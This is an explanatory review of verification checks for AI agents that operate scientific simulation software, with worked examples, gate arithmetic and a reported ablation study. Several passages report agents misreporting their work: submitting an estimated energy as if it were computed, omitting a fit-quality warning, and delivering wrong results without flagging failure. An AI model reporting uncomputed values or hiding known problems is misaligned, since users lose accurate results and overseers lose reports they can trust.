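# Verification scaffolds and self-checking routines for AI agents that use scientific software

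## Silent errors in scientific software and the routines meant to catch them

Simulation programs, or solvers, do much of the calculating in chemistry, materials science and engineering, and language models can now operate them. An agent that does this takes a request in ordinary language, writes the input files, starts the solver, reads the output and reports a result. Its scaffold is the software around the model, which consists of prompts, tools, loops and sometimes other agents. The verification scaffold is the part that checks inputs, runs or results. People build it because a solver can finish normally even when it has been given the wrong problem.

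In molecular dynamics, for example, a program computes the forces on every atom, moves the atoms forward by a tiny time interval, and repeats. Suppose the user asks for an interval of 2 femtoseconds (1 fs is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds). An agent that sets 1 fs disobeys the user and wastes computing time, but the physics is still correct. At 3 fs the run completes and the output looks ordinary, but the thermodynamics is wrong. At 10 fs the simulation crashes.

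*An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to sort errors by their effect and by how easy they are to notice. A benign error leaves the result physically sound. A loud error causes a crash or a plainly unphysical result, as when an agent sets the temperature to 3,000 K instead of 300 K. A silent error lets the run finish without an error message but produces a plausible, wrong result. The boundaries are a matter of degree, as Park and colleagues note, and a user who never looks at the result will miss even an absurd one.

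### Where errors enter

*Agentic Scientific Simulation* (Lie, Møyner and colleagues, 2026) describes JutulGPT, an agent that builds models of oil and water flowing underground. The agent searches the solver's documentation for worked examples, writes code, passes it through a static checker, runs it, reads the resulting messages and revises the code until the run completes. In one case, the static checker missed that the agent had given a fluid-density function the wrong arguments, and the run stopped. The agent read the error message and corrected the call, and the next run finished in 33 seconds. This loop works well for errors that produce a message, because the message describes what to fix.

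When the solver accepts a wrong input, the loop gets no error message to act on. In one test, Park and colleagues had an agent write scripts for LAMMPS, a widely used molecular dynamics program, to track how far lithium ions drift through a liquid electrolyte. The instructions required removing the momentum of the whole system's centre of mass, but the agent turned on the analysis option "com", which subtracts the motion of the selected atoms' centre of mass instead. The simplest version of the agent made this mistake in 99 of 100 scripts, all of which had valid syntax.

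Errors can also originate in the user's request. People rarely specify a simulation completely, and solvers fill the gaps with defaults. JutulGPT logs its assumptions, but Lie and colleagues found that the log never includes choices made by solver defaults. The resulting model may be physically valid but not the one the user intended.

Solvers differ in what a completed run proves. JutulDarcy, the solver beneath JutulGPT, finishes only if errors in mass conservation fall below set tolerances and its equations converge, so Lie and colleagues treat completion as a certificate of physical validity in the sense of the governing equations. That seems fair, but one of their own transcripts contains an error that completion could not reveal. The user had asked for two simulations of water pushing oil toward a well, one favourable and one unfavourable. In its working notes, the agent wrongly paired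 the thinner, more mobile water with the favourable case, although it got the pairing right in its later explanation. The solver would have completed both runs under either label.

Errors can also arise when the agent reads or reports the output. In the electrolyte study, an analysis agent made a wrong assumption about the contents of a LAMMPS log file and so chose the wrong moment of one simulation as the starting point for the next. An array can also lose a dimension when it is saved to the results file. *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wind-velocity array with 52 points and 3 components, where the raw data also had 20 time samples. Sometimes an agent reports a number that it did not compute. *Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of chemistry tasks, describes an agent that planned eight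 quantum-chemical calculations and had four of them refused for exceeding its computing budget. The agent estimated the missing energy by scaling a correction from a different molecular shape, and submitted a value twice the reference.

An error can become silent at the last step, the writing of the report, because of what the agent leaves out. In four of Park and colleagues' full runs, the straight-line fit used to calculate the lithium diffusivity fell slightly short of the required quality, which meant that the simulation should have run longer. In three of these runs, the agent reported the fit quality, said that the fit was inadequate and recommended extending the simulation, and the human graders called the error benign. In the fourth, the agent left out the warning and the graders called the error silent, although the calculation was no worse than in the other three.

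### How often completed runs give invalid results

Crucible has 1,078 tasks, from designing molecules to interpreting spectra, and gives agents 75 chemistry tools. Fixed code grades the answers, mostly against published reference values. The best of 14 models scored 0.545 out of 1. Liu and colleagues found that agents often submit chemically invalid results even though their tools ran successfully. On the simulation tasks, values outside the permitted tolerance made up about 78% of failed answers. On tasks requiring quantities such as energies and reaction barriers, all 14 models made errors even in runs where every calculation finished within budget.

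In one such run, the agent chose a highly accurate method but combined it with a basis set (the family of functions that represents the electrons) that lacked the spread-out functions a negatively charged ion needs. All six calculations completed, and the agent reported a reaction barrier of −14.0 kcal/mol. Other errors were smaller. For most models, more than half of the wrong values fell within twice the tolerance, which is 1.0 kcal/mol for energies and 2.0 kcal/mol for barriers. A chemist might accept some of those values for rough work.

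The urban-wind study separates completion from correctness more directly. Its scoring gives up to 60 points for structure (the required files, readable data, a record of the run, raw output) and up to 40 for numbers, which an independent program recomputes from the raw output or checks against references. On 30 tasks in OpenFOAM, a common fluid-dynamics package, a plain agent scored 60 points or more on 28 but earned numerical credit on only 6. At least 22 tasks therefore had a complete set of deliverables but no numerical credit. Zero credit can mean that the reported value could not be recomputed, rather than that it was wrong. Qu and colleagues also ran only one model, once per task.

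A few studies report error rates per run in narrower settings. When Park and colleagues gave the electrolyte workflow to a single agent 30 times, 17 runs passed, one had a loud error and 12 had silent errors. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026), an agent produced valid factory models in 93 of 108 attempts, and every remaining failure was a model that ran but gave wrong answers. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) reports silent failures in 42% of 134 cases for a pipeline without its checking agent. This figure needs independent confirmation because Yang is the sole author and works for a company, and the paper gives the same 42% for a subset of only 12 development problems. The tasks in these studies differ too much for an average rate to be meaningful.

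These figures also depend on the scoring method. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026) reports that in some configurations on FoamBench, a set of OpenFOAM tasks, scores from a language model's judgment of execution differ by roughly 20 percentage points from scores from a strict numerical check of the flow field. A benchmark that checks only whether the code ran cannot detect silent errors.

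### The routines

Developers have built six kinds of routine to catch silent errors. Some use fixed code, which applies the same rule every time, and others rely on a model's judgement.

| Routine | When it acts | What it looks at | Fixed code or judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation | Before the solver starts | Syntax, units, option names, conditions the user fixed | Mostly fixed code |
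| Log parsing | During and after the run | Error messages, warnings, convergence records | Fixed code for known patterns, a model for the rest |
| Mandated sanity checks | After the run, before the report | Properties any correct solution must have, such as conserved mass | Fixed code, or code the agent must write itself |
| Expected-magnitude assertions | Once a number is available | The value against a range set in advance | Fixed code; a person or model sets the range |
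| Cross-method comparison | After a second, independent calculation | The difference between two answers | Fixed code compares; a person or model picks the second method |
| Critic agents | Before the solver starts or before the report | Scripts, logs, the agent's history, the result | A model's judgement |

Any of these becomes a gate if the agent cannot run the solver, submit or report until the check passes.

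Input validation ranges from trivial to fairly demanding. Park and colleagues' system does a dry run of each new script in LAMMPS, which catches only syntax errors. WindPilot, the scaffold that Qu and colleagues built around their plain agent, reads the solver's configuration files and compares them with the user's conditions. In one task, three simulations are allowed to differ only in ground roughness, so wind speed, wind direction, mesh and turbulence model must match across all three. If one does not, WindPilot returns the names of the file and the field to the agent.

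After the run, WindPilot compares the reported arrays with the raw samples element by element and recomputes the main result where it can. Each check returns pass or fail, or unknown if the task's public definitions are not enough to decide. Park and colleagues use a lighter routine that combines a summary with a magnitude assertion. For each output structure, fixed code lists the composition and cell volume and looks for pairs of atoms closer than 0.55 ångström, which is shorter than any chemical bond.

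A critic agent can check for problems that nobody wrote a rule for. In Park and colleagues' system, two separate model calls read the working agent's full history and vote. A single vote to reject, or a large enough share of milder concerns, sends the work back with comments. A vote that the agent has fabricated results fails the task outright. The vote takes place before the job goes to the cluster for the LAMMPS agent, and when the agent declares a task complete for the others. WindPilot calls its reviewing model only after the fixed-code checks have passed, and at most twice per task. Yang groups five gates before the run and an audit after it under one "Judge Agent".

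Each routine misses some errors, and which ones it misses depends largely on where its standard of correctness comes from. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira found all the silent errors they reported by comparing the agent's models with reference models. Park and colleagues' claim that silent errors leave no signal in the outputs, so that only inspecting the script can catch them, is therefore too strong as a general statement.

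### Measuring a check and measuring an agent

A check has a detection rate, the share of wrong results it flags, and a false-alarm rate, the share of correct results it flags. Neither means much alone, because a check that rejects everything detects every error. A rule that reaction barriers must be positive would have stopped the −14.0 kcal/mol answer, but it would also reject some correct answers, since certain gas-phase reactions of this type have true barriers slightly below zero relative to the separated reactants. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026), a study of finite-element code (programs that compute how structures deform), accounts for both rates by counting a model-written test as successful only if it accepts the reference program and rejects every faulty program assigned to it.

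Researchers test what a check contributes by running an ablation, in which they remove the check, keep the other components, and measure what changes. Many studies instead add components one at a time, so each gain depends on the components already added.

Agents vary from run to run, and a single success rate hides that. Hamdi and colleagues therefore give every task five trials and report three numbers. The first, function correctness, is the plain average success rate. Pass@3 estimates the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds, and Pass^3 the probability that all three succeed. With n trials, of which c succeed, and with C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the estimates for one task are

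Pass@3 = 1 − C(n − c, 3) / C(n, 3)

Pass^3 = C(c, 3) / C(n, 3)

With three successes in five trials, the average success rate is 60%. There are ten ways to pick three of the five trials. Every pick includes at least one success because there are only two failures, so Pass@3 is 100%. Only one pick contains all three successes, so Pass^3 is 10%.

Five trials give only a coarse estimate for a single task, since pass^3 can only be 0, 10, 40 or 100%. If the agent's true success rate were 60% and the trials were independent, it would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in three trials and a 22% chance of succeeding in all three. The estimates become useful when averaged over many tasks.

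Hamdi and colleagues note that Pass@3 also does not measure whether the agent can tell its correct attempt from its wrong ones. An agent with a high Pass@3 and a low Pass^3 can often produce the right answer, but not dependably, and a good check could help it choose the correct one.

### Fewer silent errors, or more solved tasks

Any of these routines can be judged by whether it reduces silent errors and whether it changes the agent's measured capability, which is the share of tasks the agent solves. A routine can do well on the first measure and badly on the second, because a check can reduce silent errors simply by withholding answers.

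In a hypothetical example, an agent attempts 100 tasks and reports 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, all silent errors. Its developers add a gate before the report with a 75% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, which stops 30 wrong answers and 6 right ones. Silent errors fall from 40 to 10, but right answers also fall from 60 to 54. The number of solved tasks can rise only if the agent repairs runs that the gate stopped. Repairing 12 of those 36 runs would bring the total to 66.

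The usual benchmark scores cannot separate these effects. Hamdi and colleagues count a run without a submission as unsuccessful, and Liu and colleagues give it zero, the same as a wrong answer. Stopping the 30 wrong answers therefore leaves the score unchanged, and stopping the 6 right ones lowers it, so a gate that protects users can make the agent look less capable. To show the benefit, a benchmark must count wrong reports and missing ones separately.

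## What each kind of check can and cannot catch in principle

Long before language models ran simulations, engineers checked them through verification and validation. Verification tests whether a program solves its equations correctly, by comparing its result with a known solution of the same equations. Validation tests whether those are the right equations for the real system, by comparing the result with experimental data. Oberkampf and Trucano (2002), in *Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics*, treat verification as mainly a matter of mathematics and validation as mainly one of physics.

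A steel bar shows the difference. It sticks out horizontally from a clamp, is 1 m long and 20 mm square in section, and carries a load of 100 N at its free end. The textbook formula for how far the end sinks is

deflection = FL³ / (3EI)

where F is the load, L the length and E the stiffness of the material, about 200 GPa for steel. I depends on the shape of the section, and for a square of side a it equals a⁴/12. The formula gives 12.5 mm, and a program that solves the equations of linear elasticity should give nearly the same.

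At a load of 600 N, the formula and the program both give a deflection of 75 mm. But a bar of mild steel that yields at 250 MPa would start to deform permanently at about 330 N and fold at the clamp at about 500 N (ignoring any hardening of the steel as it deforms). The program has correctly solved equations that are wrong for that load.

Most of the classical theory concerns what Oberkampf and Trucano call acknowledged errors, whose source the analyst already knows about, such as the use of a finite mesh. They classify input and programming mistakes as unacknowledged errors, and say that no straightforward method exists for estimating or bounding them. Agents usually run established solvers, so many of their mistakes are input mistakes. Checks that developers borrow from this tradition, including the tests of well-posedness, convergence and error size in Yang's Judge Agent, therefore have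 the strongest theoretical support for the errors that depend least on the agent's own choices.

### Four classical checks on one bar

A conservation check compares what goes into a system with what comes out. For the bar, the clamp must push up with 100 N and resist a turning moment of 100 N·m. This check catches a load that the agent failed to apply or applied twice, but not a wrong material. If the agent enters the stiffness of aluminium, 70 GPa, the bar sinks 35.7 mm instead of 12.5 mm, but the force and moment at the clamp don't change, because they depend only on the load and its position. Likewise, when heat flows steadily through a wall, doubling the conductivity doubles the heat entering and leaving, so the two still balance.

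To check symmetry, the agent can turn the load sideways. The section is square, so the deflection must not change. If it does, the mesh or the section properties probably differ between the two directions. This check can't catch an error that affects both directions equally. For example, if the agent mistakenly makes the section 25 mm square, the deflection is 5.1 mm either way. Oberkampf and Trucano describe another version, in which the analyst solves half of a symmetric problem, then the whole problem, and compares the results. However, some symmetric problems have asymmetric solutions. The wake behind a round cylinder swings from side to side over a wide range of flow speeds, so an agent that required symmetric flow at every moment would reject a correct simulation.

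Mesh-convergence studies deal with the error that comes from dividing the bar into a finite number of elements. A coarse mesh of simple elements is often too stiff in bending. Suppose three meshes, each with elements half the size of the previous ones, give deflections of 9.62, 11.78 and 12.32 mm. The answer changes by 2.16 mm and then by 0.54 mm, a quarter as much. The observed order of accuracy, meaning the power of the element size with which the error shrinks, is

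order = ln(2.16 / 0.54) / ln 2 = 2

If the method's theoretical order is also 2, the error left on the finest mesh is about 0.54 / (2² − 1) = 0.18 mm, and the extrapolated answer is 12.50 mm. This procedure, Richardson extrapolation, requires a smooth solution and meshes already fine enough for the error to shrink at the expected rate. Oberkampf and Trucano warned in 2002 that analysts often don't show that these conditions hold, and that complex, realistic simulations can hardly ever reach full convergence on the computers available. Computers have become more powerful since then, but people have used much of the added power to run larger problems. An agent that only runs two meshes and sees little change has even weaker evidence of convergence than an analyst who extrapolates without showing that the conditions hold.

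Even a perfect convergence study misses the aluminium error. The three answers then converge at the same order, to 35.7 mm.

Many solvers stop and log "converged" when two successive iterations differ by less than a set tolerance, but the remaining error can be much larger than that difference. If each iteration removes only 1% of the remaining error, a last change of 0.001 mm leaves an error of about 0.1 mm. For steady problems, Oberkampf and Trucano prefer to iterate until the residual, the amount by which the current solution fails to satisfy the equations, has fallen by five or six orders of magnitude. An agent that only searches the log for a success message depends on whichever criterion the solver used.

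Comparison with an analytical solution catches the aluminium error, since 35.7 mm is far from 12.5 mm. But such solutions exist only for very simple shapes and physics, and a simple case can leave part of the program untested. For example, steady flow through a long straight pipe has an exact solution, but the terms for advection, the transport of momentum by the moving fluid, are zero in that flow. A program with the wrong sign on its advection terms would still match the pipe solution, even though it would get the flow around a bend wrong.

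Two errors can also cancel each other, as Oberkampf and Trucano point out. If the mesh makes the bar 30% too stiff and the agent enters a modulus of 154 GPa instead of 200, the program outputs 12.5 mm and the comparison passes. A second check on finer meshes helps here, because the answer rises to about 16 mm.

Exact solutions are scarce, so the method of manufactured solutions starts with a chosen solution and derives a problem that it solves. For example, substituting u = sin(πx) into −u″ = f gives the source term f = π² sin(πx). The program then solves the equation with that source, and its output should approach sin(πx) at the expected rate as the mesh becomes finer. Salari and Knupp ran blind tests of the method in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*. By Oberkampf and Trucano's account, they tried it on 21 coding mistakes, and it exposed every one that prevented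 the program from solving its equations correctly. It cannot find mistakes that only make the program slower. It also tests only the solver's code, so it cannot catch an agent's input errors, such as a wrong modulus that makes a correct solver return the wrong deflection.

### How wide to make an expected-magnitude band

An expected-magnitude assertion needs only a rough estimate and a permitted range around it, which is less than any of these checks need. With a factor of ten either way, the range for the bar runs from 1.25 to 125 mm. If the agent enters the load as 100 kN instead of 100 N, a linear program reports that the end of the one-metre bar sinks 12.5 m, and the assertion catches the error. The mesh that is 30% too stiff gives 9.6 mm and passes, as does the aluminium bar. A bar whose free end the agent has accidentally prevented from rotating also passes, because it sinks 3.1 mm,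 a quarter of the correct amount.

A narrower band catches more of these errors but also rejects more correct results, because the estimate is uncertain. Suppose correct answers are normally distributed around the estimates with a standard deviation of 10%. The figures for different bands are then as follows.

| Band around the estimate | Correct results rejected | Results rejected when the mesh is 30% too stiff |
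|---|---|---|
| ±10% | 32% | 96% |
| ±20% | 5% | 66% |
| ±30% | 0.3% | 18% |
| Factor of ten | Practically none | Practically none |

No width does well on both counts. The only way to improve both columns together is to make a better estimate.

The agent can use a tight band where the formula is accurate, but it has to know where that is. The bending formula ignores shear, which hardly matters for the one-metre bar. For a 60 mm bar with the same cross-section, shear adds about 9% to the deflection, so a band of ±5% around the formula's result would reject a correct three-dimensional simulation. Setting a tight band is harder in research, where people often run a simulation because nobody can predict the answer to within 10%.

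### The arithmetic of a gate

The earlier example followed one gate through 100 tasks. For any gate, let p be the share of runs that are silently wrong before it acts, d its detection rate and f its false-alarm rate. If the gate withholds every flagged result, then, as shares of all runs,

silent errors reported = p(1 − d)

correct results reported = (1 − p)(1 − f)

correct results withheld = (1 − p)f

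If p = 0.30, d = 0.5 and f = 0.1, silent errors fall from 30% of runs to 15%. Correct reported results also fall, from 70% of runs to 63%, because the gate wrongly holds back 7%. The user receives a result in 78% of runs, and 81% of those results are correct, compared with 70% before.

Oberkampf and Trucano compare verifying a code to building a legal case, in which evidence accumulates but never amounts to proof. Each passed check is one piece of evidence. It multiplies the odds that a result is wrong by (1 − d)/(1 − f), where d is the fraction of wrong results the check flags and f is the fraction of correct results it flags. With the same numbers as before, this ratio is 0.56. If a check flags wrong and correct results equally often, the ratio is 1 and a pass carries no information.

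The gate flags 22% of runs. Call r the repair rate, the share of those runs that end as correct, reported results. Success is then 63% + 22% × r, which exceeds the original 70% only if r is above 7/22, or 32%. In general the break-even repair rate is

(1 − p)f / [pd + (1 − p)f]

which is simply the share of flags that are false alarms. An agent that could recognise every false alarm and resubmit those runs unchanged would break even without repairing anything.

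How a check affects silent errors depends on what the scaffold does with runs that the agent fails to repair. Some scaffolds withhold the results of these runs, while others let the agent report something anyway, for instance once it has used up its attempts.

| What happens to flagged runs | Correct | Silent errors | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Gate withholds all of them | 63% | 15% | 22% |
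| Agent repairs half, gate withholds the rest | 74% | 15% | 11% |
| Agent repairs half, reports the rest anyway | 74% | 26% | 0% |
| Agent repairs a fifth, gate withholds the rest | 67% | 15% | 18% |
| Agent repairs a fifth, reports the rest anyway | 67% | 33% | 0% |

If the agent repairs one fifth of the errors the gate flags and withholds the other flagged results, the gate halves silent errors, but the agent solves fewer tasks than it would without the gate. The same repair rate leaves more silent errors than having no gate if the agent must always report a result. Silent errors can rise this way only if the agent breaks some correct runs while responding to false alarms.

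A gate's value also depends on how good the agent already is. If p drops to 0.05 and the check stays the same, the gate flags 2.5% of runs correctly and 9.5% wrongly. False alarms then make up 79% of its flags, and the break-even repair rate rises to 79%. A check that helps a weak agent solve more tasks could therefore make a strong agent solve fewer, even though it still halves the strong agent's silent errors.

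Developers often combine several checks. If two checks each detect half of the wrong results and their misses are independent, together they detect 75%. If each also flags 10% of correct results and these false alarms are independent, the combined false-alarm rate is 19%. If both checks miss the same errors, the second does not raise the detection rate.

### Why agreement between two methods can mislead

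Cross-method comparison depends heavily on this kind of independence. If two methods really do fail independently, they will seldom produce the same wrong number, and agreement is strong evidence. But they can share a source of error, such as a misread request or a wrong constant in a common input file. Let s be the probability that both methods contain the same error and give the same wrong answer because of it. Let e be the probability that a method goes wrong by itself when there is no shared error, and c the probability that two separate errors lead to the same wrong answer. Then

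agreed wrong answers = s + (1 − s)e²c

The second term can be tiny, especially when the answer has several digits, but the total can never fall below s, however precise the two methods are.

For example, suppose each method alone is wrong 30% of the time and s is 10%, so that e is about 22%. If separate errors never produce the same wrong answer, the two methods agree on the right answer in 54% of cases, agree on a wrong answer in 10% and disagree in 36%. About one in six of the agreed answers is wrong. Adding more methods with the same shared error and taking a majority vote can raise the share of correct answers towards 90% but not above it.

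In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and a voter takes the majority output. Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs also fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. As Ganssle recounts, 27 programmers each wrote a version from common requirements, and each version went through one million automated tests. Many versions failed in the same way on the same inputs, and the experimenters rejected the independence model at the 99% confidence level.

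Knight and Leveson limited that conclusion to the one problem their programmers had solved, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* they describe their subject as a single aspect of N-version programming. Failures that are not independent may still differ enough for voting to help, but an engineer cannot reliably estimate how often versions will fail together by multiplying their individual failure rates. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

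The idea has returned because language models have made extra versions easy to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) observes. Versions from one model share its training and usually the same wording of the request, which is a reason to expect a higher s than among the 27 people in Knight and Leveson's experiment, though that experiment cannot show how much higher. Hamdi and colleagues found that the agent's code and its reference calculation shared an assumption or error in 71 (28.5%) of the failed submissions they analysed. A critic agent can have the same problem if it reads the same request and the working agent's explanation.

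Disagreement between codes can also be uninformative. Oberkampf and Trucano describe a study by Hatton in which nine implementations of the same published algorithm, written in the same language and given the same input data, agreed to only one or two significant figures. A tight tolerance would have flagged nearly every pair, including any that were accurate enough for their purpose. In *On the role of code comparisons in verification and validation*, Trucano, Pilch and Oberkampf accept that comparing codes may help with verification, but they rank other verification tasks above it and call its use for validation improper and dangerous.

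The value of a second method depends on what it shares with the first. For the bar, a second finite-element program that reads the same input file shares every number in it, so it tests little beyond the first program's code. A hand calculation that starts again from the request shares only the agent's interpretation of that request. A ruler measurement of a real bar shares neither the input numbers nor the interpretation, provided someone has set up the bar the user had in mind.

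### When the agent answers the wrong question

Suppose the user wanted the load halfway along the bar, but the agent put it at the end. The correct deflection of the free end is 3.9 mm, and the agent reports 12.5 mm. The clamp forces balance. Turning the load sideways gives the same deflection, and the mesh study converges at second order. The result matches FL³/(3EI) because the agent chose the formula for a load at the end. A second solver gives the same result. The model is consistent and its solution is accurate, so every check that assumes the agent read the task correctly will pass.

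Classical validation does not fill this gap. Under the definition that Oberkampf and Trucano use, validation measures a model's accuracy "from the perspective of the intended uses of the model", which presupposes that the validator knows the intended use. This was a reasonable assumption when the analyst who built the model had also discussed the problem with the client. With an agent, the intended use may be described only in a few sentences of a prompt.

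Misreadings can also be small and local. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026), which studies agents that set up simulations with several kinds of physics, describes agents assigning permissible values or materials to the wrong region and using operating schedules that differ from the one requested. Input validation that checks each value separately misses these errors because every value is allowed somewhere in the model. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira treat it as an open question whether agents' errors in simulation modelling are the kind that building and running the model can catch.

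Automated checks can also miss an omitted term. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) reports that AI-generated code for simulating tritium in materials lacked the term for tritium released as defects anneal away. The code was valid and looked plausible, but it overestimated the trapped tritium. Adversarial human review and extensive testing revealed the error, which automated checks alone had not found. A manufactured solution would have exposed the missing term only if the tester had derived it from the full equations rather than the incomplete ones in the code.

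The same problem occurs in data analysis, where there is at least a rough count of it. *Fail Loudly* (2026) examined 580 zero-scoring runs from three benchmarks, all by DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly verifies its own work. In 405 of them (69.8%), the agent delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting any failure. That percentage is of failed runs, not all runs, and it includes mistakes other than misread questions. Still, it shows that repeated verification can leave most of an agent's failures unreported.

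Misreadings of the question limit what internal checks can achieve, because an answer to the wrong question can still be consistent. Suppose 30% of runs are wrong, and a third of those are consistent answers to the wrong question. Even if internal checks caught every other error and raised no false alarms, they would miss the errors in 10% of all runs, and 87.5% of the results they accepted would be correct.

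To get past that limit, a check needs information that did not come through the agent's reading of the task. In tests of their atomistic system, Park and colleagues had a language model compare each script with a list of yes-or-no criteria fixed beforehand, such as whether the time step was 1 fs. This works because the list describes the intended procedure separately from the script. If the agent writes the list, any misreading of the task will carry over into it. A separate reader who sees only the original request may notice a load in the wrong place, but the chance of this again depends on how often the reader and the agent misunderstand the same sentence. If the request is ambiguous, another reading will not help, and the agent has to ask the user.

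## Experiments that add or remove checks before the solver runs

A check that runs before the solver starts has no results to examine, so it can only compare the input files with the solver's rules and the user's request. But it takes seconds, while the calculation it stops might have occupied a supercomputer for hours. In *LatticeMind*, Vegh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured what such a check contributes by removing it from a working system of the same name. The system runs calculations in density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method for computing the properties of materials and molecules.

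### From the request to the solver

Many DFT tasks need several calculations in a row, and the later ones read files that the earlier ones saved. For example, to find the density of states of iron, which is the number of electron states available at each energy, the program first guesses how the electrons are distributed. It then computes the resulting electric potential, solves for a new distribution, and repeats until the old and new distributions agree. It saves this electron density, and a second calculation reads it to find the states. If the second input file points to an old density from another structure, the program may still finish and produce a plausible curve.

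LatticeMind first searches the solver's documentation and any files the user supplied. A language model then turns the request into a workflow contract, which lists the stages, the files each stage must read and write, the links between stages, and the checks that must pass before each action. For iron, the contract requires the density-of-states stage to read the saved density. Other agents then choose settings, build the atomic structure and write the input files.

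Fixed code checks these files against the contract and a set of rules for the solver. The rules cover which input fields exist, what type of value each one takes and which fields each type of calculation needs. The code also runs simple checks on the geometry and checks the paths to the pseudopotentials (files that stand in for an atom's inner electrons). Most of the tests used the DFT program RESCU, whose "rho.in" field names the density to reuse. LatticeMind may start the density-of-states stage only if that field points to an existing output of the preceding stage.

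When a check fails, LatticeMind sends the specific error back to the agent that wrote the faulty file. The agent corrects the file and the code checks it again. The experiments allowed at most three repairs before the workflow stopped. If the checks pass, the solver starts. In interactive use, the user must approve this step too.

### Removing one part at a time

For the ablation, Vegh and colleagues compared eight variants on 23 tasks, mostly harder ones with several stages. They ran each task three times per variant with GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, for 69 runs per variant and 552 in all. A script outside the system scored the runs. To pass, a run needed the required files and links, and values within a set tolerance of the reference.

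| Variant | Runs passed, of 69 | Pass rate | Runs completed but not passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 69 | 100% | 0 |
| No workflow contract | 60 | 87% | 3 |
| No documentation | 58 | 84% | 3 |
| No repair before the run | 55 | 80% | 3 |
| Run first, repair after a failure | 49 | 71% | 4 |
| No validation gate | 40 | 58% | 4 |
| Model alone, with documentation | 1 | 1% | 0 |
| Model alone | 0 | 0% | 0 |

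The last column is the difference between the completion rates and pass rates that Vegh and colleagues report.

Removing the gate lowers the pass rate the most, by 42 points, but it also disables repair, because the repair loop acts only on errors that the gate finds. The variant that keeps the gate but drops repair passes 80% of runs, so about 22 of those points come with the gate and 20 with repair.

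The 22-point difference is odd, though, because Vegh and colleagues describe the gate in that variant as only rejecting bad projects, which cannot make them good. The likely explanation is that the validation code also rewrites inputs. It converts known aliases into the names RESCU accepts, and in the main benchmark this kind of cleaning raised the share of inputs that obeyed the rules from 37.9% to 84.1%. If the code also did this here, much of the gain credited to checking comes from automatic correction.

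Removing only the contract from the complete system lowers the pass rate by only 13 points, because the gate and the repair loop catch many of the errors the contract would have prevented. This is the better estimate of what the contract adds to a system that already has a gate. Vegh and colleagues call the contract the largest single gain because the pass rate rises from 1% for the model with documentation to 58% for the system with documentation and a contract, but that step also adds the other agents.

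In the run-then-repair variant, as in the more common design, an agent writes the inputs, starts the solver and responds to whatever goes wrong. Its repair loop acted on 14 failed runs and fixed 5. Because this variant also lacked a contract, its 71% result doesn't isolate the effect of repair timing.

It also used more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), at about 102,000 per passing run against 49,000 for the complete system. Part of the difference comes from failed runs, because the per-pass figure includes their tokens. The average per attempt was only about 72,000. But token counts leave out the computing time that the solver spent on runs that were bound to fail, so they probably understate how much the complete system saves.

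The ablation shows that the complete system finishes many more tasks correctly, but not how many silent errors it prevents, meaning wrong results that would otherwise have reached a user unnoticed. Without the gate, 4 of 69 runs completed but failed the scoring, compared with none for the complete system, and a difference that small could be due to chance. Some of the runs counted as incomplete may also have been silent errors, for example if a stage read the wrong density and finished normally.

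### The full benchmark and a second solver

Vegh and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the full set of 44 RESCU tasks. Each model attempted each task once and passed all 44. Of the 132 runs, 119 passed the gate without repair and 13 passed after one repair, although some of those 13 flags may have been false alarms. With only 44 attempts, a model that passes every task could have a true pass rate as low as 92%.

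The team then adapted the rules and documentation to VASP, the most widely used DFT program, and LatticeMind passed all 19 tasks in a smaller set. GPT-5.4-mini alone wrote inputs that ran to completion in 7 of the 19, an easier standard than LatticeMind had to meet. That is far better than its result on RESCU, presumably because its training data contained much more VASP input. A gate therefore probably helps most with solvers that are rare in the model's training data.

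Thirteen of the VASP tasks required a later stage to reuse a saved density, and the model alone never set up that link. In a few of them it recomputed the density at every stage, which wastes computing time but can still give the right answer. The RESCU scoring counts a missing link as a failure anyway, so the benchmark partly rewards the behaviour that the contract enforces.

The same team wrote the gate's rules and the benchmark. They fixed the prompts and scoring criteria before the runs, but the published figures come from a June 2026 rescoring of runs completed in May. Four of the six authors list Nanoacademic Technologies, a company in Montréal, as an affiliation, and a fifth, Hong Guo, co-wrote the paper that describes RESCU's method. This doesn't make the results wrong, but people who know the solver this well can write unusually good rules for it, so a group adapting the design to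 an unfamiliar program might gain less.

### Valid input, wrong physics

Vegh and colleagues credit the measured gain to the checks on files, fields and links. The agents choose the physical settings, and the researchers leave physical validity to convergence tests and expert review. The final values matched the references, so the agents' settings were good enough for these materials, most of which are well known. The ablation did not include valid input files with physically wrong settings, such as sampling the crystal too coarsely.

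In one of the VASP tasks, the benchmark accepts 0.8 eV as zinc oxide's band gap (the range of energies that no electron in the crystal can have) because the chosen DFT approximation gives that value. The measured gap is about 3.4 eV, so a correct calculation that passed every check would still give the wrong value to a user who wanted the real gap.

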